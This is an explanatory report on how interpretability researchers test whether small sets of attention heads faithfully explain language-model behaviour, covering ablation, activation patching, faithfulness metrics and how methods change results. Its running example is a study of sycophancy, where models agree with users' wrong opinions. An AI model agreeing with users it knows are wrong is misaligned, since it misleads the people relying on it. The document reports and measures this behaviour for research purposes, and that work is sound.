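# Faithfulness tests of circuit explanations: single-head flips and logit-difference shifts

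## Attention heads, logits and interventions

A circuit explanation is a claim that a small part of a neural network produces one particular behaviour of the whole. In language models, that part is usually a handful of attention heads, small units of which a large model has hundreds or thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what such networks compute internally, check these claims with faithfulness tests. They switch off or replace parts of the model while it runs and compare the result with the intact model's. They can check whether the answer changed (a flip) or measure how far the model's scores for the rival answers moved (a shift), which can happen even when the answer stays the same.

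An intervention can shift a model's scores without changing its answer. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, in twelve openly available models. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 1,600 attention heads, Pandey switched off all the heads and then restored a single one. The model agreed with 41% of the wrong opinions, compared with 1% when intact. In Mistral-7B, the same procedure moved the scores towards agreement, but the model still agreed with none of the wrong opinions. Interpreting either result requires knowing what a head does, where the scores come from and what "switching off" a head means.

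### The residual stream and the logits

A language model turns each token of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Circuit research builds on the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every token position has a running state called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this state and adds the result to it, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added.

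Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) both add vectors to the state at each position. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a vector from the state at each position up to the current one, takes a weighted average of these vectors using weights called the attention pattern, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the state at the current position. An MLP processes each position separately. The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are summed, so a researcher can remove one without changing the others in that layer.

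At the end the model takes the state at the last position and multiplies it by one fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is one score per possible next token, the logit. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* writes the logit as a sum, and the 2023 paper does so layer by layer; with the attention layers split into their heads it reads

$$\text{logit}(t) = u_t \cdot x_0 + \sum_{\text{heads}} u_t \cdot h + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} u_t \cdot m$$

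where $u_t$ is the fixed vector for token $t$, $x_0$ the starting vector, and $h$ and $m$ are the outputs of the heads and MLPs at the last position. Each component thus has its own share in each logit. The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the final state just before the multiplication, so the shares add up exactly only once that scale is fixed. A last function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities.

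### The logit difference

Pandey's test prompt for sycophancy has the form "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?", where q is a trivia question and w a wrong answer to it. Let q be "What is the capital of Australia?" and w "Sydney", and suppose that the model replies with "Yes" or "No". The logit difference is then

$$LD = \text{logit(Yes)} - \text{logit(No)}$$

If the logit of "Yes" is 11.0 and that of "No" is 12.0, the logit difference is −1.0 (these numbers, like all those for the Sydney prompt below, are invented). A model that always outputs the higher-scoring token, as it does in Pandey's experiments, then replies "No". It would also reply "No" at −0.1 or −6, because only the sign determines the answer. The size shows how far the model is from giving the other answer. At −1.0, the softmax gives "No" about 73% of the probability that the two tokens share.

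This holds only while the two tokens are the main candidates. If "Actually" has a logit of 12.5, the model's reply begins with neither "Yes" nor "No", but the logit difference is still −1.0. Much of the probability can lie outside the pair, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early, small language model, picks the missing name at the end of a sentence. For example, if Mary and John go to the store and "John gave a drink to" someone, the right name is "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, yet the right name received only 49% of the probability on average.

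As Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*, the subtraction also has the advantage of cancelling anything that raises both candidates' logits equally. A head that adds 2 to the logits of both "Yes" and "No", perhaps because the prompt ends in a yes-or-no question, has no effect on the logit difference.

### Behaviours, prompt pairs and head sets

In this kind of research, a behaviour is a specified pattern of answers on a specified set of prompts. Sycophancy here means answering "Yes" to wrong opinions put in the template above. Pandey tested only single exchanges, so the results may not carry over to a long conversation in which the user keeps insisting.

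To find the components involved, researchers compare prompts that differ in one detail. Pandey's paired prompts ask the same question and request confirmation of an opinion, and they differ only in the opinion given, which is wrong in one ("Sydney") and right in the other ("Canberra"). Any difference in a head's output between the two runs therefore comes from the opinion. The head may be responding to the error or merely to the words "Sydney" and "Canberra", and only an average over many pairs (Pandey used 200 for each task) can separate these possibilities. The comparison misses heads that do the same job on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

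Another way to make the second prompt is to keep the words and add random noise to the vectors of the key ones. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the two methods identified different heads as important in the same model. They recommend swapping words because noise may push the model into internal states that ordinary text never produces, though they call their evidence for this tentative.

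A head set is the group of heads identified in an explanation as responsible for a behaviour. A circuit is the part of the computation that supposedly produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the model's network of components. Their circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, each with a different job. Pandey uses the word more loosely, for a small set of heads that plays a similar role in several tasks. Neither study's head set includes MLPs. This omission matters because Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could not do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

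Pandey selected heads by measuring how much each one's average output at the last token differs between the two kinds of prompt, and then did the same with true and false statements in place of opinions. Heads near the top of both rankings form the shared set, 16 heads in Phi-4 and 24 in Mistral-7B. K is the number of heads on which an intervention acts, whether it keeps, restores, patches or removes them, so a K=1 intervention concerns a single head. (Pandey also writes K for the length of the rankings, 40 heads in Phi-4, which is a different quantity.)

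### Why observation does not settle the matter

Such a ranking shows that a head's output varies with the opinion, but not that the answer depends on that output, because later components may not use it. Pandey compared this measure with the effect of replacing each head's output in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The two correlated at between 0.41 and 0.61, which is well short of what would make them interchangeable.

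A head that puts most of its attention weight on "Sydney" does not necessarily determine how the model uses that token. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the evidence in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Jain and Wallace constructed attention patterns very unlike the learned ones and got the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing highly weighted tokens often changed little, while removing tokens with low weights sometimes did great damage. When Michel and colleagues removed whole heads, those with the highest average weights were not reliably the important ones.

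Another line of work trains small classifiers, called probes, to recover facts from a model's internal state. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit this work with a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but add that researchers must be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what a probe could read and what influenced the output in image models that count objects. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the parts of the state belonging to the objects, although those parts had no influence on the output. In the middle layers, those parts did influence the output, but the probe could barely read the count from them.

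Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe can decode and what drives a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer falsely when asked whether statements were true, then broke a truth probe down into its component features and removed some of them from the running model. Removing features that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own preference for "True" or "False" flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing equal numbers of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. What the probe read therefore had some bearing on the answer but was a poor guide to what drove it, and it took removing the features to show this.

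### Ablation and activation patching

Suppose that on the Sydney prompt one head contributes −3.0 to the logit difference and the rest of the model contributes +2.0, giving the earlier total of −1.0. On the Canberra prompt, the same head contributes +0.5 and the rest +4.0. Suppose also that intervening on the head doesn't change what the rest contributes. The table shows how the basic operations would then affect the logit difference.

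| Prompt | Operation on the head | Head's contribution | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | none | −3.0 | −1.0 | No |
| Sydney | zero ablation | 0 | +2.0 | Yes |
| Sydney | mean ablation | −1.2 | +0.8 | Yes |
| Sydney | resample ablation, one draw | −2.4 | −0.4 | No |
| Sydney | patch from the Canberra run | +0.5 | +2.5 | Yes |
| Canberra | none | +0.5 | +4.5 | Yes |
| Canberra | patch from the Sydney run | −3.0 | +1.0 | Yes |

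Ablation means replacing a component's output with something that no longer carries information about the prompt. Zero ablation, the simplest kind, replaces the output with zeros, but it is easy to get wrong. Model code usually multiplies the outputs of all the heads in a layer by one shared matrix, so zeroing numbers after that step removes a mixture of heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this mistake with the correct procedure on a copying task and found that the measured effects of the heads were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.057).

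Even when zero ablation is done correctly, zero is an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues object that later components may depend on a head's usual output as a kind of constant, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of prompts. The average keeps what is the same across the set and loses what varies, so the choice of set matters a good deal. If the head contributes −2.9 on average over wrong opinions and +0.5 over right ones, a set with equal numbers of both gives the −1.2 in the table. A set of wrong opinions alone gives −2.9, and the logit difference barely moves (to −0.9). The head then looks unimportant only because the average has preserved the information the ablation was meant to remove.

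Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, drawn at random. The substitute is therefore an output the head actually produces, which an average may not be. The result depends on which prompt is drawn. The draw in the table comes from another wrong opinion and leaves the answer at "No", whereas a draw of +0.3 from a right opinion would bring the logit difference to +2.3 and flip the answer. Researchers therefore repeat the draw and average the results.

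Activation patching also copies an output from another run, but that run uses the matched prompt. Zhang and Nanda describe three runs. The first processes the "clean" prompt and stores the outputs of the model's components, the second processes the "corrupted" prompt, and the third repeats the second with one component's output replaced by its stored output from the first. In Pandey's experiments the right opinion is clean and the wrong one corrupted, so patching copies a head's output from the Canberra run into the Sydney run. In the table this moves the logit difference from −1.0 to +2.5. Zhang and Nanda divide such a shift by the gap between the two unpatched runs. Here that is 3.5 out of 5.5, so the patch has restored 64% of the difference.

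One can also patch the other way, from the Sydney run into the Canberra run. The first direction tests whether the head's output is enough to produce the other prompt's answer, and the second tests whether the original answer survives without that output. Nanda considers success in the first direction much stronger evidence, because many components matter to an answer but few can produce it alone. With the invented numbers, both directions shift the logit difference by 3.5, but only the first flips the answer, because the Canberra run started further from zero.

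The assumption that the rest of the model stays the same is the least realistic part of the example. In a real intervention, the model recomputes everything after the altered head, so the outputs of later components change too. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that normally contribute little to predicting the right name, but take over when the heads that usually predict it are removed. A head's share in the sum can therefore differ a great deal from the effect of removing it, which can only be found by running the altered model.

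## What it means for a head set to be faithful

The effect of removing a head shows only when the altered model runs, so the obvious way to test a whole head set is to ablate every head outside it, run the model, and check whether the behaviour remains. This is a keep-only test. If the behaviour remains, the set is sufficient for it, and researchers call the set faithful. But "remains" can mean several things, and a set that passes under one definition can fail badly under another.

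### Three criteria from GPT-2 small

The definitions come from Wang and colleagues, who described a circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Write M for the intact model and C for the circuit. F(M) is the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name over many such sentences. F(C) is the same average when every head outside C is mean-ablated. Their first criterion, faithfulness, requires a small gap between the two:

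$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the intact model's 3.56, which gives the often-quoted figure of 87%. That figure was measured with one method of ablating the rest of the model, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that it changes with the method.

A circuit can meet this criterion and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose that a model contains two identical copies of a mechanism and answers correctly if either copy works. A circuit consisting of one copy is perfectly faithful. Now remove that copy from both the circuit and the model. The circuit has nothing left, while the model carries on with the other copy. The second criterion, completeness, rules this out by requiring that circuit and model stay alike whichever part R of the circuit one removes from both:

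$$|F(C \setminus R) - F(M \setminus R)| \ \text{is small for every } R \subseteq C$$

(Wang and colleagues call the removed part K, but this report uses K for the number of heads.) Nobody can try every R, because 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the gaps stayed small. They then added heads to R one at a time to widen the gap, and found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. They acknowledge that their circuit is therefore incomplete by their own standard.

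The third criterion, minimality, excludes passengers. For every component v of the circuit there must be some R, not containing v, such that removing v as well makes a large difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (R \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus R)|$$

The formula allows R to be removed first because of cases like the two copies. In a circuit containing both, removing a head from one copy changes nothing until the other copy is gone. Every component of the GPT-2 circuit passed, but the standard was low enough that some passed by changing the score by only about 1% of its original value.

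Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit for comparison. It lacks the backup heads, which take over when the name movers are removed, and the negative name mover heads, which lower the score of the right name. Its faithfulness score was 0.1, at least as close to the model as the fuller circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the fuller one. However, removing heads at random and in whole groups showed that the simpler circuit was less complete.

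Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that completeness tests are seldom used because they are complicated and resource-intensive, and that no definitive alternative has appeared. Circuit evaluations therefore depend heavily on the faithfulness score and how researchers calculate it.

### Distance and recovered share

Some faithfulness scores are distances, such as the gap |F(M) − F(C)| and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit assign to every possible next token, and it is zero only if they agree on all of them. It therefore also captures a shift towards a third answer, which the logit difference misses.

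Other scores express the circuit's result as a share of the model's:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The share is 0 if the circuit performs the same as ∅ and 1 if it matches the intact model, but it can also fall below 0 or exceed 1.

The score also depends on the choice of floor, F(∅). The 87% is F(C) divided by F(M), which treats F(∅) as zero. If the ablated outputs came from prompts with the opposite answer, ablating everything might fully reverse the model's preference, making F(∅) −3.56. The same circuit, with the same logit difference of 3.10, would then recover 94%, and a circuit with no preference between the names would recover 50%.

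Measuring the same circuit by a distance and by a share can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is faithful. In the invented example below, the intact model has a logit difference of 2.0 on a prompt with only two possible answers, and ablating everything reduces it to 0. The last column gives a score used in *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026), which converts a distance into a share by dividing the circuit's KL divergence from the model by the divergence when everything is ablated, then subtracting the result from 1.

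| Part of the model kept | Logit difference | Distance from the model | Recovered share | KL-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 2.0 | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| circuit A | 1.7 | 0.3 | 85% | 0.98 |
| circuit B | 6.0 | 4.0 | 300% | −0.07 |
| nothing | 0 | 2.0 | 0% | 0 |

Both circuits recover at least 80%, and B looks better by that measure. Only A comes within 0.5 of the model's logit difference. Circuit B is twice as far from the model as an empty circuit is. The KL-based score, which can't exceed 1 because a divergence is never negative, also ranks B below the empty circuit.

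Circuit B overshoots, meaning that the isolated set shows more of the behaviour than the intact model does. Phi-4 also overshot when Pandey restored a single head. An overshoot suggests that something outside the set normally suppresses the behaviour. The set may well contain the components that push towards the answer, but it doesn't explain why the intact model gives that answer less strongly or less often.

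One-sided thresholds are common. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance, and that criterion by itself would admit circuit B. They reduced the risk by choosing connections by the absolute size of their estimated effects, so the circuit could also include components that work against the right answer. Selecting only helpful components would raise the scores but represent the model less accurately.

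### A shortfall and an overshoot

Some real circuits undershoot the full model and others overshoot it. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to an interpretation that later words overturn. "After the politician signed the bill" seems to need a comma next, but "was" can also follow, in which case "the bill" begins a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" can end there or continue with "was too long". The circuits in this study consist of features rather than heads. A feature is a pattern that a separately trained network, called a sparse autoencoder, identifies in the model's internal activity. The score is the recovered share, calculated as above.

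In Pythia-70m, the circuit for the "knew the song" type had 155 features and a recovered share of 0.20. The circuit for the "signed the bill" type had 65 features and a recovered share of 3.48, so its preference was nearly three and a half times the intact model's. In the larger Gemma-2-2b, the recovered shares for the two types were 0.07 and 0.23, respectively.

Hanna and Mueller think the overshoot probably means that the circuit lacks many important features that lower the score. When they lowered the threshold for including a feature, the score drifted towards 1, though not steadily, which fits this explanation. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, far too many to interpret by hand.

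Their method of averaging may also have contributed. They calculated the share for each sentence and then averaged the shares, which makes the result sensitive to sentences on which the model's logit difference is close to zero. For example, suppose the floor is zero and the circuit's logit difference is 1.0 on each of ten sentences, while the model's is 2.0 on nine of them and 0.1 on the tenth. The shares are 50% nine times and 1,000% once, so their average is 145%, whereas dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's gives 55%. The study had only 24 sentences of each type, so a few with a logit difference near zero could have had a large influence on the 3.48.

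The features could still be important despite both scores. Hanna and Mueller switched off the features in Pythia that detect grammatical objects and turned up those that detect subjects, or did the reverse, along with related features for clause boundaries and verbs. This reversed the model's preference for both types of sentence, while doing the same to random features had practically no effect. The experiment showed that these features influence the answer, which is useful but a much weaker result than showing that they can replace the whole model.

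### Performance and resemblance

In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the confusion to researchers using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help the model do a task, while others want every component with a strong effect, including those that hinder it. Many studies mix the two goals, for example by searching for both helpful and harmful components and then treating a higher score as always better.

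The benchmark therefore has a separate measure for each goal. Both start from the recovered share, written f, and follow it as the circuit grows. Let $C_k$ be the circuit that a method finds when it may use at most a proportion k of the model's edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Then

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

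CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of recovered shares, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate both from ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. A method whose circuits recovered 300% at nearly every size would have a CPR close to 3, which looks very good, but its CMD would be close to 2, worse than the CMD of about 1 for a method whose circuits recovered nothing.

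*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends CPR for finding circuits that make a model perform well and CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one. CMD is therefore the better fit for sycophancy. A head set that maximises agreement with wrong opinions can be mistaken for a good explanation, even though the intact model may agree with very few of them.

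*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, a 2025 paper on finding circuits, objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying strong negative components. Such methods put these components into their circuits early, which lowers the recovered share and raises the CMD. The objection is fair if the aim is to rank components by importance, but weaker if the claim is that a small circuit accounts for the behaviour, because a circuit that recovers 40% doesn't behave like the model, whatever the reason. CMD remains in use, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports it for a method tested on Llama 3.1.

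Covering many sizes prevents researchers from picking the size at which their circuit looks best. But the integral weights every size equally, so four-fifths of it comes from circuits with more than 20% of the model's edges. If circuits recovered nothing until they contained over half the edges, the ten-point approximation would put their CMD at about 0.75, and randomly chosen edges did score between 0.68 and 0.75. The method with the best overall results scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the Mary-and-John task across four models. Such a score is good evidence that the method ranks edges sensibly. It is little help in judging a set of 16 heads in a model that has 1,600, for which the share and the distance at that size are more informative.

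### Overlap with a known circuit

A new circuit can share most of its components with one that researchers have already worked out by hand and still be wrong. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) found that this happens often in GPT-2 small.

Part of their evidence concerns edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effect of replacing each edge without replacing it. Earlier work had shown that its circuits overlap well with those found by hand. Hanna and colleagues ran the circuits, replacing everything outside them with activations from a matched prompt. On one task, continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, the method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Other methods did better because they gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which is essential for this task. Two circuits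 can therefore share nearly all their components and still differ in a connection that the rest of the circuit depends on.

Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits on each other's tasks. One task asks for a country ("Tirana, the capital of") and another for a category ("diamonds, and other"). The overlap between the two circuits was 0.58, meaning that 58% of the components found in either circuit were in both. The category circuit recovered 61% of the performance on the country task, but the country circuit recovered only 20% on the category task. A single overlap figure can't explain both results. It also doesn't show that the category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it. The circuits for two variants of a number-comparison task had a similar overlap of 0.64, and each worked well on the other's task.

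Overlap and faithfulness correlated strongly over all pairs of tasks, at 0.86. Hanna and colleagues point out that circuits with almost nothing in common predictably fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical ones predictably succeed. Overlap predicted little in the middle range, where a researcher would most want guidance.

For Pandey's shared head sets, the overlap between the two rankings is a reason to suspect a common mechanism, but it doesn't show that the heads can produce either behaviour without the rest of the model.

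### Averages, answers and mechanisms

Someone who calls a head set faithful may mean that it reproduces the model's average score, that it reproduces the model's answer on each prompt, or that it works as the explanation describes. These claims need different evidence.

A matching average is the easiest kind of match to achieve. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of +2.0 on each of ten prompts, while the circuit has +5.0 on six of them and −2.5 on the other four. The circuit's average is also +2.0, so its distance from the model is zero and its recovered share is 100%, yet it gets four of the ten prompts wrong. A circuit with +1.0 on every prompt recovers only half of the score but gets all ten right. The 87% is calculated from averages, so we can't infer from it how many sentences the circuit completes with the right name.

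The errors cancel because F averages over the prompts before anyone compares the circuit with the model. Averaging the absolute gaps on individual prompts prevents this, as does averaging KL divergences, because neither quantity can be negative. Even then, a small average gap doesn't guarantee the same answers. If the model's logit difference is +0.1 and the circuit's is −0.1, the gap is small but the answer has flipped. Establishing that a head set reproduces the model's answers requires comparing them prompt by prompt.

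A keep-only test can support the claim about the average if the researcher counts an overshoot as a failure, and the claim about individual answers if the researcher records them. This support is limited to the prompts and the type of ablation used. The test can't establish that the heads work as described, because different mechanisms can produce the same output. Wang and colleagues' two circuits came equally close to the model's average although one lacked whole groups of heads.

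Khadka adds three checks because a circuit with a high faithfulness score may be an artefact of the search that found it. The first removes the circuit from the intact model to see whether the behaviour collapses, which tests whether the circuit is necessary. The second replaces the circuit with a random one of the same size. The third tests whether the circuit contains the components that earlier studies identified, so it measures overlap and has the weaknesses that Hanna and colleagues described. Passing the first two makes it much more likely that these particular connections matter, but none of the three tests what the components compute.

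To test that, researchers have to intervene on the information that a component is supposed to carry. Mueller and colleagues do this in a separate part of their benchmark. Suppose the explanation is that a model adds 17 and 25 by working out whether to carry a one, and that a certain part of its internal state holds the result. The researcher replaces that part with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the explanation is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. Mueller and colleagues used a training procedure to find the part of the state that best fitted this description. At the best layer, the model gave the predicted answer in 65% of cases for Llama-3.1 8B and 35% for Gemma-2 2B. For multiple-choice science questions, where the hypothesis was that a part of the state holds the letter of the answer, the figures were 99% and 94%. Both models can answer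 the questions in these tests, because the researchers discarded those that a model got wrong, but the proposed explanation of how they do it fits far better for the science questions than for addition.

Another way to test an explanation is to check its predictions about new prompts. If GPT-2 small finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, then repeating the right name too should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues caution that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also note that the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name respond to the second "Mary"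 in ways that their explanation doesn't cover.

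## How switching off the rest of the model changes the verdict

A keep-only test replaces every output outside the head set, and researchers have not agreed on how to do this. Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that no two used the same method. When they retested three of the published circuits with other methods, the scores changed a great deal. The GPT-2 circuit's score, for example, rose from 87% to well over 100% in one version of the test.

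They list six choices. The researcher decides how finely to divide the model (into layers, heads or single neurons, for example), whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends to particular later components, what to replace it with, and at which token positions. The other two are whether to damage a run on the clean prompt or repair a run on the corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

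A keep-only test starts from a clean run and holds the outputs of heads outside the circuit at replacement values, so the clean signal can reach the answer only through the circuit and whatever else the researcher has left on. Repairing a corrupted run inside the circuit lets more of the model contribute, although the two tests look equivalent. The heads outside the circuit then work from a state that already contains the restored outputs, so they can pick up the clean signal and help produce the answer.

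### What a replacement removes and what leaks through

Zero ablation removes everything a head writes, while replacing the head's output with its average over a reference set keeps whatever is constant across that set. On Pandey's prompts, this would include any signal that the user wants an opinion confirmed. Replacing the output with one from another of these prompts also keeps that signal, but adds whatever is particular to the other prompt. A matched prompt shares nearly all its words with the original, so the replaced heads still carry much information about the prompt being tested.

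For one of the circuits that Miller and colleagues retested, the result depended on the prompt that supplied the replacement outputs. This circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, completes sentences such as "Babe Ruth plays the sport of", with three possible sports. When they replaced every component's output with an average, the model gave the right sport about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they took the outputs from a sentence about a player of a different sport, neither the model nor the circuit on its own was ever right, because the replaced components were supplying the wrong sport. Miller and colleagues add that this doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, since they wanted to find where the model retrieves the fact, not everything it needs to output it.

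In a test of sycophancy, the same kind of leak could produce a false success. Replacement values from prompts with correct opinions may push the model towards "Yes", so it might agree with a wrong opinion no matter which heads the researcher kept.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information the head carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, such as the names Tom and Lucy in a sentence about Mary and John. Spoofing may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with what the other components carry and put the model in a state it never encountered in training. Researchers who want to know what a head contributes are interested only in deletion.

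To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the output with whichever constant does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here M(x) is the intact model's prediction on prompt x, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between them. Like a*, zero, the mean and an output from a randomly drawn prompt do not depend on x. They all delete the same information, so any damage beyond that of a* must come from spoofing. On the Mary-and-John task, for the median component, the best constant, a*, did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, even under mean ablation, two-thirds of the damage came from the substitute rather than the loss of the original.

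The best constant is less suitable when the model gives the same answer to every prompt. If a model rejects nearly all wrong opinions, for example, a constant that pushes towards "No" will reproduce its answers without any information about the prompt, and those answers will be wrongly attributed to the kept heads. The Mary-and-John sentences avoid this problem because the right name changes from one sentence to the next, so no constant can supply it.

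The choice of ablation value also affects the size of the circuit. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, a 2024 paper on cutting models down to the parts one task requires, reports that zero ablation was too aggressive and that its circuits had to include more components to perform well.

### Heads, connections, positions and MLPs

Suppose an explanation of the Sydney prompt involves two heads. Head A picks up the word "Sydney" and passes it to head B, which lowers the score of "Yes". If the researcher keeps both heads whole, A's output also reaches every later MLP and contributes directly to the logits. The test leaves both of these routes open, though neither is part of the explanation.

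To keep the connection from component A to component B but close A's other connections, the researcher replaces individual connections (edges) instead of whole heads (nodes). The researcher first runs the model on a replacement prompt and stores the outputs, then assembles each component's input separately so that B receives A's real output and every other component receives A's stored output. An even stricter test separates whole paths from the prompt to the answer, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so this test is often impractical.

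An explanation may also assign a head a role at only one token position, such as the last. If the researcher keeps the head on at every position, the test also includes its effects at the other positions. Keeping it on only at the specified position tests the explanation as stated.

MLPs can't move information between positions, so even with all of them on, information about "Sydney" can reach the last position only through a kept head. But the MLPs still transform the kept heads' output and process the prompt's own words. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the Mary-and-John task consists of moving information between tokens, so they treated the MLPs as part of the direct route from one head to another. The resulting score measures the named heads together with every MLP in the model.

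### The 87% under other methods

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but they tested it by replacing whole heads. The replacement values were averages over sentences built from the same templates with three unrelated names, about seven sentences for each template. Miller and colleagues measured the effects of varying this procedure.

| Change to the test | Recovered share |
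|---|---|
| replace connections instead of whole heads | higher |
| use outputs from single sentences instead of averages | lower |
| stop distinguishing between token positions | lower |
| average over more sentences | higher |
| calculate the share for each sentence before averaging | higher |

When the test replaced connections and respected positions, the median share was well over 100%. This version is the closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed, so the result is evidence against the circuit as they drew it. The connections they left out probably lower the score in the intact model, and testing whole heads had restored many of them.

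The number of sentences probably matters because an average over a handful of them still contains traces of their particular names, which fade as the set grows. The share was also higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second.

Even with the same method, the shares varied widely from sentence to sentence. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

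The third circuit, in a four-layer model without MLPs, predicts the name of the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. Its score is the share of prompts on which the right name has the highest logit. When Miller and colleagues replaced the connections outside the circuit, the score was much higher with averages than with outputs from other prompts. Keeping the circuit's connections only at the positions in the published description lowered the scores, which suggests that much of its computation happens at positions the description omits.

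### Later evidence from automatic searches

These results date from 2024 and concern circuits that people had worked out by hand. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined circuits that an algorithm had found in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a repeated series of random words, so the right continuation of "A B C D … A B C" is D. The algorithm tests connections one at a time and removes a connection if replacing its values with those from another prompt barely changes the model's predictions. The researchers ran it three times in each model on words from each of four frequency ranges and on a mixture, which gave 75 circuits.

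The algorithm had apparently been choosing among many interchangeable sets of connections, which made the circuits look specialised. In the largest model, two circuits for different ranges shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. But when the researchers added the connections found for only one range to those found for every range, accuracy on the other ranges rose by 81% to 97% as much as accuracy on the range itself. Repeated searches within a single range also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about as well on the data of the others.

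To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The tests detected the difference in the six models where separate ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same pattern as copying. The researchers did not test whether circuits specialise by token position, because the algorithm made one decision per connection for all positions.

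Their comparison of whole components with single connections shows how easy the usual test can be to pass. When they kept only the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62. When they kept the full output of the components where those connections start, it was between 0.51 and 0.99. The largest model had the largest difference, 85 percentage points. The set of common connections is deliberately incomplete, so the gap for a full circuit could be smaller.

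Replacing connections raised the score in Miller and colleagues' test of the GPT-2 circuit but lowered it here. The two results are compatible because keeping whole components restores connections that the circuit leaves out, which raises the score if those connections help the answer and lowers it if they hinder it.

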